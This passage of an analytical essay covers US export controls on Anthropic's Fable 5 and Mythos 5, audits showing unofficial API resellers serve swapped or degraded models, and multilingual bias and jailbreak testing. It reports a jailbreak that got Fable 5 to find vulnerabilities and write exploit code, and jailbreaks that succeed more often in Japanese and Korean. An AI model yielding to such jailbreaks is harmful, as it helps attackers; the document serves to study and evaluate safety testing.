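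An export can also happen without anything leaving America. Under the deemed export rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there has, in law, exported it to the country the foreigner comes from. A foreign engineer who studies a design in California can take the knowledge home, so showing him the design may have the same effect as mailing the drawings to him there.

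It is much less clear that someone who types a question into Claude receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

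The government could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release, and Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese laboratories would support this argument. But Harvard Law Review draws a comparison with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

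In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) suggested another argument. A single answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking particular answers. But the letter covered both models entirely, so a Canadian needed a licence even to get help with a job application.

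Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The second concerns goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. On 23 June Legion, a legal technology start-up with developers in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

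The order's legal basis therefore looks weak, at least as applied to ordinary users. Anthropic understandably complied anyway, because keeping the models online to test the law would have risked prosecution.

### Two accounts of the danger

According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the reason given in the letter was officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Lutnick didn't explain which uses he had in mind.

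The immediate trigger seems to have been a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said this made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the letter hadn't gone through an interagency review because it didn't need one.

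Another possible reason for the order is that officials were worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos, according to a report mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody in government raised the matter with it.

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic reported that it tried the exploit on eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and that all eight could produce the same demonstration. If so, a Chinese intelligence service without access to Fable 5 could still have gotten this particular ability from Kimi.

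Anthropic ran these tests itself, and officials may have worried more about what else the technique could unlock than about the one exploit. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has published no assessment of its own, so outsiders can't compare the two accounts, but on the public evidence Anthropic has the better case about this jailbreak.

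Some commentators suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order. The government later asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models, which counts somewhat against this suspicion, though it threatened only Anthropic with prosecution.

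### What Commerce lifted

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the restrictions came off in stages.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Open to the public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Still off | Selected US organisations, including their foreign staff |
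| From 1 July | Open to the public worldwide | Selected US organisations, with talks about adding others |

Gold (2026) reported in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* that the letter of 26 June let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 but gave no permission to release Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This is understandable because the government could name a short list of companies that defend critical infrastructure, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

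Accounts of the final step differ. S&P Global calls the reversal partial, and in July the National Law Review described Mythos 5 as still limited to approved US institutions. But Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, even for deemed exports. Anthropic also says Commerce lifted the controls on both.

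Most likely, the legal restriction ended for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic continued to choose who could use Mythos 5, as it had from the start, but now consulted the government about whom to add. For a foreign organisation waiting for access, this may have felt much like a licence requirement, but it was harder to challenge because there was no longer an order to contest in court.

Commerce could restrict access to a model again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the department kept the power to withdraw access. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary process in a 2 June executive order. Under that process, developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release.

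An older rule could also return. In January 2025 the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both say the Trump administration rescinded this rule. But according to the National Law Review, Commerce had only announced that it would stop enforcing the rule, so the text was still in the regulations in July 2026. Commerce planned to formally rescind and replace it by the end of September.

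### Could Anthropic have blocked only foreigners?

Anthropic could not have cut off only foreigners, because almost none of the hundreds of millions of people with access to Fable 5 had shown it an identity document when the letter arrived. It had been asking for documents since April, but only from a small number of suspicious accounts.

The identity documents Anthropic accepts would often not have shown whether the order applied to a user. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which foreigners living in America can hold. A passport shows citizenship but not permanent residence, so a Russian with a green card would have failed a passport check even though the order didn't apply to him. Anthropic also needed to know where each user was. The letter covered exports to any destination as well as to any foreign person, so on its plain wording it also covered an American using Fable 5 from Berlin.

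Business customers would have been even harder to sort. A hospital or software company has one account, and its employees and customers may all send requests through it. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could make a deemed export if a foreign contractor used the model indirectly, for example through an internal tool that passed requests to it. Checking the passport of the person who opened the account would not have revealed the contractor's nationality.

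Wrongly admitting someone would also have had much worse consequences for Anthropic than wrongly excluding an American. If Anthropic had verified a million people as American with 99.9% accuracy, each of the thousand errors could have been a violation of federal law. Wrongly excluding a thousand Americans would have led to some complaints. With those incentives, a company will exclude far more people than the rule requires.

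Given a few weeks, Anthropic could probably have reopened Fable 5 to individual Americans willing to prove their citizenship and location, though most business users would still have had no access. A contributor to Tech Policy Press raised the possibility that the complete shutdown also served a political purpose, and it did make the order hard to ignore. Neither point shows that Anthropic could have cut off access selectively on a Friday evening.

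The government soon stopped sorting individuals. Its letter of 26 June instead approved organisations and exempted their foreign employees. A French analyst at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but an American working alone could not.

The dates give little reason to think Anthropic introduced its identity checks because of the order. It started them two months earlier, and it presented the July change to its privacy policy as a way for people with flagged accounts to appeal. The order may still have made the company more interested in its users' nationalities, but nothing Anthropic has published about the episode connects the two.

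### What happened to testers

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to both models on 12 June. Rozenshtein had warned that such controls could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. The letter of 26 June restored the employees' access to Mythos 5 but, according to Mayer Brown, made no exemption for Fable 5. For the next four days, they could apparently use Mythos 5, the less restricted model, but not Fable 5, whose safeguards the company was repairing.

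The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Nobody seems to have reported publicly whether it kept any access between 12 and 30 June. It probably didn't, because the letter made no exception for allied governments and Britain's request for one failed. There also seems to be no public account of what happened to private evaluators and academics, except that all ordinary customers lost access.

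Some testing continued. CAISI examined the new safeguards before Fable 5 returned, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that "expert safety researchers" were still red-teaming the model. Anthropic didn't name the researchers, who may have been its own staff.

The eighteen-day shutdown could also have forced the researcher with 500 prompts to repeat work. If she had started on 10 June and sent 700 requests a day, she would have had about 2,100 of her 5,000 answers when Anthropic turned the model off. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, it had a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocked more harmless coding and debugging questions than before. Anthropic tells users when it blocks a request and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. If any of her prompts concerned software flaws, her June and July answers would come from two different systems, and she would have to repeat the first batch.

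### When a test releases controlled information

Commerce withdrew the order, but one problem remains for testers because it concerns what a model writes rather than who may use it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that some answers from frontier models can themselves be export-controlled technology. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks are designed to draw out such answers, so they could release controlled information to whoever runs them.

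Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa tests an unreleased model at a laboratory in California. If the model gives him information necessary to produce a controlled item, the laboratory may have made a deemed export to India without a licence. No such information is released if the model refuses all his requests, so the legal risk is greatest when the test succeeds in drawing it out, and neither he nor the laboratory can know beforehand whether it will.

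A cautious laboratory might let only American staff read the answers, or exclude foreigners from this work entirely. Either would leave fewer people able to do it. The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials had considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June. The article in Homeland Security News Wire instead proposes published, risk-based rules for vetting these employees. A separate presidential memorandum in June had already listed personnel vetting as something security agencies could help AI companies with.

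Vetting testers would serve the June order's stated purpose better than restricting access by nationality. The government feared foreign intelligence services, but citizenship is a poor guide to who works for one. The order shut out British government testers. Its definition of a foreign person did not automatically include a company incorporated in Delaware and owned from Beijing, though the order did cover that company's foreign staff. Anthropic's ownership rule would have barred the company outright.

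### How other governments responded

Britain spent several days lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order ended the offer days later.

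At the G7 summit in France that month, French President Emmanuel Macron objected to Washington's power to "turn off the switch" overnight. He thought its use would hurt the countries that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it. According to the National Law Review, he made the remark at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that the leaders and companies did not discuss the directive. Macron may have made a general point that everyone present understood, without anyone negotiating over the order itself.

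After Commerce lifted the controls, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission wanted to intensify talks about Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. A minister from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls instead of having them imposed. RUSI expects the episode to push countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones. Chatham House argues that denying foreign safety institutes access to American models weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.

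In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, finally began testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and the Financial Times reported that AISI hadn't received it before launch, although comparable American organisations had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the FT's claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI's pre-release testing. No export order was in force, and Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials suspected that American companies were aligning themselves with the Trump administration. But the decision could have been specific to this model, since OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month.

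## Unofficial resellers and the research that relies on them

Researchers who can't get official access to a model, or can't afford it, sometimes turn to a shadow API run by an unofficial reseller. The buyer sees the advertised model name and price, but not which model wrote the answer or what instructions that model received.

A programmer who gets code through an unofficial reseller can run it to see whether it works, but the researcher with 500 prompts has no such check. A refusal to give her weapon instructions is useful evidence only if it came from the model she names in her paper.

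### How many papers used a reseller

The best evidence on how often researchers use shadow APIs comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which covers papers accepted in 2024 by two large conferences, ICLR (machine learning) and ACL (language technology). Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 had code that called a language model's API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. That is 23% of the papers that used an API, but only 1% of those with public code.

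The team then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that used the same resellers. When they found a new reseller, they searched for that one too, and continued until they found no more. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. The papers had nearly 6,000 citations in total by December 2025, although in places Zhang and colleagues attribute that figure to the most popular service alone.

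The search started from known resellers, so it can't show what share of all research relies on them. It also misses papers without public code, and it may include a few papers whose authors left a reseller's address in their code but ran the published experiments through an official account.

The team has been writing to the authors but hasn't published the titles of their papers. This is fair to the authors, most of whom had no reason to know about the risk, but it means a reader has to look through the code to find out whether a particular result is affected.

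Most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where OpenAI and Google don't offer their APIs. Regional limits aren't the only reason to use a reseller, since the services in the study also sold models from DeepSeek, whose customers in China don't need an intermediary. One service sold GPT-5 at 71% of OpenAI's price. Sixteen of the 17 services took Alipay or WeChat payments, which helps students without an international credit card.

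Buyers know little about the sellers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. A laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university set up one service, which listed the source of some of its models as unknown. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the team revised its paper. A red-teamer who uses such a service gives the operator her prompts and any harmful answers they produce, and she can't tell who keeps copies.

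### Two tests of a model's identity

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H. They tested the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model sold by one service.

Their main test was fingerprinting, which works because models differ in how they phrase their answers and reason. A tool called LLMmap sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions, turns the answers into numbers, and measures how far these are from the numbers for each of the 60 models in its database. It reports the closest model as the match, even if the endpoint runs a model that isn't in the database.

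The other test, Model Equality Testing, checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source, without trying to name the model. Suppose the official model picks option B on a question 70 times out of 100, and the reseller's model picks it 40 times. A gap that large would hardly ever occur by chance if both were the same model with the same settings. The test applies this reasoning to many answers at once.

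To find out how often the tests go wrong, the team set up six endpoints of its own. Three ran the advertised model and three ran a different one.

| Test | Honest endpoints it wrongly flagged | Swapped endpoints it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Equality of outputs | 4.7% | 18.7% |

These rates come from only three kinds of swap, so the tests may do worse on others.

Of the 24 reseller endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right model, but at more than 1.25 times the official model's usual distance. If all 24 had served the model they advertised, a 3% error rate would have produced less than one false alarm on average, so chance is a poor explanation for 11. The equality test flagged 40 of 66 comparisons, compared with about three expected if the endpoints had served the advertised models.

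Some of the mismatches look like cheating. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its endpoint matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Four of the eleven cases are harder to explain as cheating, because the endpoint matched a larger or newer model from the same family. For example, H's GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5, which costs five times as much at OpenAI. A reseller has little reason to give customers a more expensive model than they paid for, so careless routing or a fingerprinting error seems more likely.

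The matches also may not identify the exact model being served. The GPT-5 endpoints at services A and E matched GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small would probably have scored lower, so the endpoints may have been running another model that wasn't in the database.

### The right model and the wrong answers

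The most worrying result concerns endpoints that passed the fingerprint test, which included all three services' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team also gave these versions 1,273 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams and 571 legal reasoning questions. The table gives the scores from the first of three runs.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Official | Service A | Service E | Service H |
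|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint matches the right model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance from the reference | 15.2 | 19.8 | 15.4 | 17.5 |
| Medical questions correct | 83.8% | 36.9% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Legal questions correct | 77.2% | 35.2% | 34.5% | 37.1% |

Service E's fingerprint was almost identical to Google's, but its medical score was more than 46 points lower. Passing an identity test therefore doesn't show that an endpoint's results are sound.

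Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short. This would save money, because a model writes more text when it reasons at length. Researchers could easily test this by turning off the official model's reasoning and checking whether it also scores around 37%. The services might also have shortened or rewritten the prompts.

Whatever the cause, all three services probably shared it. On a question about a woman in labour who is bleeding heavily and asks to be moved to another hospital, the official model chose the right answer in all three runs, while the three resellers chose the same wrong answer in all nine of theirs. Separate faults would be unlikely to produce such similar errors and scores, but a common supplier or setting easily could.

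The equality test did better here than fingerprinting, but only on some questions. It found no difference between the official Gemini 2.5 Flash and the resellers' versions on competition mathematics, but it flagged all three services on two sets of harmful requests. A researcher checking a reseller should therefore use the kind of prompts her study will use, since a service that passes the test on mathematics may still differ on refusals.

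### How a safety study would go wrong

The team also tested the endpoints with jailbreaks, sending 100 harmful requests using four published techniques. Another model rated how harmful each answer was. Under one technique, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67.

A paper that relied on these resellers would make Gemini look much safer than it was. Over 100 requests, it would miss the equivalent of 23 fully harmful answers. A hospital that read the paper might decide it didn't need an extra filter. The score may be lower because a jailbreak only works if the model can follow it. A model that has lost most of its ability to answer medical questions may also bungle a harmful request, and the bungled answer would count as safe.

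The same thing could happen in a test of dangerous abilities. An endpoint that gets 37% on a medical exam would probably also do badly if a researcher tested whether Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon. She might report that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, when the version everyone else uses is far more capable than the one she tested.

Errors in the other direction were much smaller. Under a different technique, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.02 at OpenAI to 0.04 at service A. A paper could accurately report that the score doubled, but the increase amounts to two more fully harmful answers per 100 requests, which could be noise. A second set of 50 requests showed a similar increase, from 0.01 to 0.05. If a researcher reported a flaw of this kind to OpenAI, its staff might spend days trying to reproduce something their model doesn't do, and they might take her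 next report less seriously.

Testing through a reseller can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a rival model scores 0.80 through its official API. It is safer than Gemini, which scores 0.90 through its own official API, but it would look more dangerous if compared with Gemini's score of 0.67 through the reseller.

A reseller may also send only some of its traffic to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. If the official model refuses 80% of a researcher's prompts, a cheaper one refuses 40%, and the reseller sends a quarter of her requests to the cheaper one, she will measure a refusal rate of about 70%. With 5,000 answers, the statistical error would be only about one percentage point, so her result would look precise. Collecting more answers wouldn't remove the ten-point gap, because it comes from the mixture of models.

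### A second audit, with newer models

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in October 2026. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually gets right and cheaper models tend to get wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the reseller's score with the official one.

They flagged seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. The worst service got 41% of the Claude questions right, while the official model got them all right. If price made no difference, a gap this large between the two groups would appear about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive but unproven. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy, but this is weak evidence because their 24 endpoints came from only three sellers.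 It seems reasonable to treat a discount as a warning sign, although paying full price doesn't guarantee a reliable service.

The two audits cover different parts of the market, which makes their agreement on the basic problem more convincing. The first team studied services that researchers in China often use. The second team chose services with English websites that took credit cards or PayPal, and sent its requests from the United States. Neither sample was random, and neither team named the services.

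Neither team could establish why the answers differed. The resellers may have swapped the model or added hidden instructions. In an early trial, Wu and colleagues told the official Claude Opus 5 to decline questions it couldn't answer, and it got 6 out of 40 right, compared with 20 without that instruction. A reseller could therefore change a model's results a lot by adding its own instructions, without swapping the model.

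There are signs that some resellers do this. For one question, OpenAI's API counted 36 tokens of input, while three resellers counted more than 4,400. The extra tokens could hold about 3,000 words of instructions, though the resellers may instead have inflated the count. One of them charged for the extra tokens.

Some of the findings matter especially to people who study refusals. At one service, Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official model refused one. The researcher's prompt set includes innocent questions that sound alarming, so using that service she might have concluded that Anthropic's model was far too cautious. Another service disabled three of the team's API keys after the model had refused a request on safety grounds. The team doesn't know the operator's reason, but a red-teamer routinely provokes refusals and could quickly lose her access.

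The services also changed over time. The team repeated its tests on 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later. Nine were flagged both times, five lost their flag and two gained one. Some of the changes were probably noise, since three of the five that lost a flag had been borderline. But one service that charged the official price went from answering normally to sometimes claiming, wrongly, that nobody had yet won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature. At other times it answered the same question correctly, as would be expected if some requests had gone to an older model.

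The eleven services that the team didn't flag in the first round could still be dishonest. When the team mixed official Astra answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, its method detected the mixture only 4% of the time when Luna supplied 25% of the answers, and 78% of the time when Luna supplied 50%.

### Who can check a reseller

*KBF* (2026) describes a better test, which asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even similar models make different mistakes. In trials, it caught all 155 swaps and raised no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints. Because that sample is so small, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 17%.

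But this method, like the equality test and the method that Wu and colleagues used, compares the reseller with the official API, so the person running the check needs official access. A researcher in Beijing without that access can't run the check, though she needs it much more than a colleague in Berlin who has an official account and therefore little need for a reseller.

Fingerprinting partly avoids this problem because someone with official access can build the database and share it. But the three Gemini endpoints passed that test, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites evidence that a reseller could train a weaker model to pass it. Some resellers now display a badge saying their models passed verification. The badge is weak evidence unless it comes with the test's error rates, and even then the seller could change the model after the test.

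Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a reseller anyway test it first, repeat a few of the tests every day or every few thousand requests, and name the service in their paper. Naming it would help readers immediately and requires no access to the official model. But it means admitting in print to using a service that breaks the provider's terms, so many authors may prefer not to name it.

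### Restrictions and the use of models in science

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested how well regional restrictions kept scientists from using ChatGPT. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. They applied the classifier to about 340,000 preprints (papers posted before peer review).

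By August 2023, an estimated 22% of preprints from China showed signs of ChatGPT, compared with 11% from countries with legal access. The gap appeared before China's first major domestic chatbot opened to the public. The classifier used to detect ChatGPT wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT existed, too few to explain the difference. The study behind these estimates was later published in Quantitative Science Studies, according to Price (2025) in *Journal Article*.

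In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, its use in science did not differ significantly between countries with and without official access, so the restrictions don't seem to have reduced it noticeably. This is perhaps the more informative result, because ChatGPT was then the only major chatbot available to the public.

Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more because it helps people write in English, so the restrictions could have reduced its use from an even higher level. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still about two percentage points higher in the restricted ones. That reduces the problem, but demand could still differ between China and South Korea, for example. The study is good evidence that the restrictions didn't keep use close to zero, but weaker evidence that they had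 no effect.

It also measures the polishing of abstracts, which is much easier than safety testing. Polishing an abstract takes one prompt in a chat window, while the researcher's study takes 5,000 requests through an API. The data end in March 2024, a few months before OpenAI began to enforce its country list more strictly against API customers.

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023. According to Discover Magazine's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It*, the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about 50% for two business days and then returned to normal. Kreitmeir and Raschky, the economists who measured this, think the programmers found ways to keep using ChatGPT, though some may have gone back to working without it.

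Together with the 187 papers, these studies suggest that restrictions divert much research use to resellers rather than stopping it. They can't show how much research the restrictions prevented, because studies that were never carried out leave no preprints or code. Some careful researchers have probably dropped projects because they didn't trust a reseller. If so, the restrictions discourage the researchers who care most about data quality, and those who continue get worse data than they would have from an official account.

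The restrictions also lead researchers to spend money in a market that providers want to shrink. Anthropic has described reseller networks that ran on fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. A provider that detects such a network can't easily tell a researcher's prompts from the rest, so the researcher may lose access partway through a study, along with the network's other customers.

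### Open-weight models as a replacement

An open-weight model is the most practical lawful alternative for a researcher in an unsupported region. If she runs it on her own computers, no intermediary can swap it or add instructions, and other researchers can repeat her experiment with the same version.

Whether a researcher can replace a closed model with an open-weight one depends on what she needs the model for. Many papers use a model as a tool, for example to label data or grade answers, and an open-weight model can often do this almost as well. A study of jailbreaks in general could also use one, but a study of Claude's refusals requires access to Claude.

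The difference in ability also varies by task. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that had apparently replaced GPT-4o-mini at service H. It scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 44.6% for GPT-4o-mini, and 3.3% on competition mathematics, compared with 14.4%. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how far open-weight models lag today, but they show that an average lag can be misleading. A researcher who switched to Qwen might have lost almost no accuracy on science questions but would have lost most of it on mathematical reasoning.

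The largest open-weight models are also hard to run. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has only 640 gigabytes of memory. A university may have enough hardware, but a researcher working alone probably doesn't. She could pay a company to run the model, but she would again have to trust an intermediary, and earlier studies have found that companies selling access to open-weight models aren't always reliable either. Some hardware can produce cryptographic proof of which model it is running, which would solve much of the problem if more companies offered it.

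For questions about a closed model, the best option may be to work with someone who has official access. The researcher in Beijing could develop her prompts and grading method on an open-weight model, and a co-author in a supported country could then run the final experiment. Zhang and colleagues suggest this kind of collaboration, and estimate that repeating a typical paper's experiments takes $50 to $500 in API fees and about 40 hours of work, so the co-author would mainly be contributing time. OpenAI forbids customers to offer access to people in unlisted places, and it isn't clear whether running a colleague's prompts and sending her the answers would count. A written exception for joint research would remove that doubt, and OpenAI would still know who was using the account.

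## Safety testing across languages and countries

A researcher in Beijing can get access to a model through a co-author who has an official account, but the co-author may not read Chinese well enough to notice that an answer is insulting. A study in Thai or Kiswahili could have the same problem. If few people from a region test a model, testers can miss flaws that appear only in the region's languages or that look harmless to people who don't know the region.

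There is fairly direct evidence that local knowledge helps testers find flaws, but much less evidence that providers' account rules keep local testers out. Even skilled local testers could stay away for other reasons, such as a lack of money.

### Looking for bias in Singapore

In November 2024, 54 people from nine Asian countries met in Singapore to look for cultural bias in language models. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised the event with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. The participants came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, and most were experts in language and culture rather than AI. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages.

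According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), each team got three of the four models under codenames and worked once in English and once in a regional language. The organisers asked testers to write as ordinary users would, without trying to hack the model. Testers flagged answers they thought were biased and explained why, and a trained annotator decided whether they were right. A biased answer earned three points if it took one prompt, and fewer if it took two or three.

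Before the event, the testers voted on which kinds of bias mattered most in their countries. They started from a benchmark (a standard test) based on social biases in the United States. The Indian participants added caste, which isn't one of the benchmark's categories, so a Hindi translation of the benchmark would have had no questions about it. The Vietnamese participants chose age, but they were worried about bias against the young, because older people in Vietnam get more respect.

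The testers flagged 2,209 answers, and the annotators upheld 1,335 of them. In 86% of the upheld cases, the tester needed only one prompt to get the flawed answer. A foreigner could easily overlook some of the flaws. In a story about three Singaporean prisoners, one model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matches local stereotypes. In another case, a Thai tester supplied a false and insulting meaning for an idiom, and the model repeated it.

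IMDA didn't have outsiders test the same models for bias, so the results can't show how many of the 1,335 flaws outsiders would have missed. But the caste category and the prisoners' names are good evidence that they would have missed some.

### Were the models worse outside English?

Annotators upheld a larger share of the flags in regional languages than in English, in every category.

| Kind of bias | Share of English flags upheld | Share of regional-language flags upheld |
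|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Social class | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Country-specific, such as caste | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| All | 49.2% | 67.2% |

IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it warns that other factors may have affected the result. One could be the choice of judges. Staff affiliated with IMDA judged the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. A Singaporean official may not recognise a slur on people from Bihar that an Indian annotator would spot. The gap is widest for country-specific bias, where a judge needs the most local knowledge, so the difference in judges may account for part of it. But that category had only 198 flags in the two languages combined, so chance could also have played a role.

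The percentages also don't show how often the models gave biased answers, because they cover only the answers that testers flagged. A cautious tester who flagged only blatant cases would have had most of them upheld, even if the model was usually fair.

Some flagged responses may reflect the order of the options rather than bias. A few testers forced the model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, and IMDA suspects that the model sometimes picked whichever group came first. Asking again with the order reversed would have shown whether it did.

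In December, 308 people from seven countries took part in an online round. They flagged 3,104 answers, of which annotators upheld 61%.

### One set of prompts in ten languages

A fairer comparison between languages requires the same prompts in each. An international network of government AI testing bodies, most of them known as AI safety institutes, has tried this. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint test, a single-model pilot described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom then led a multilingual test, introduced in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025).

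The full results came out the following January in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The institutes translated all or part of a set of 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes sent them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and reported the results under the labels A and B. A third model and a person who knew the language both judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

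On average, the human judges accepted 85.1% of model A's answers and 73.7% of model B's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

The differences were much larger for jailbreaks. Japan's institute tried to get two models to ignore their instructions. It succeeded with one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and with the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. South Korea's institute looked at 127 cases in which a model's answers in Korean and English differed in substance. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in the other 29.

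English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, its acceptance rate was about 8% below that of the best-scoring other language for model A and about 14% below for model B. This comparison is slightly biased against English, because the top score among several languages will be partly due to chance.

Kenya's institute judged the Kiswahili answers. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in that language, more than the usual gap with English. Some answers mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question.

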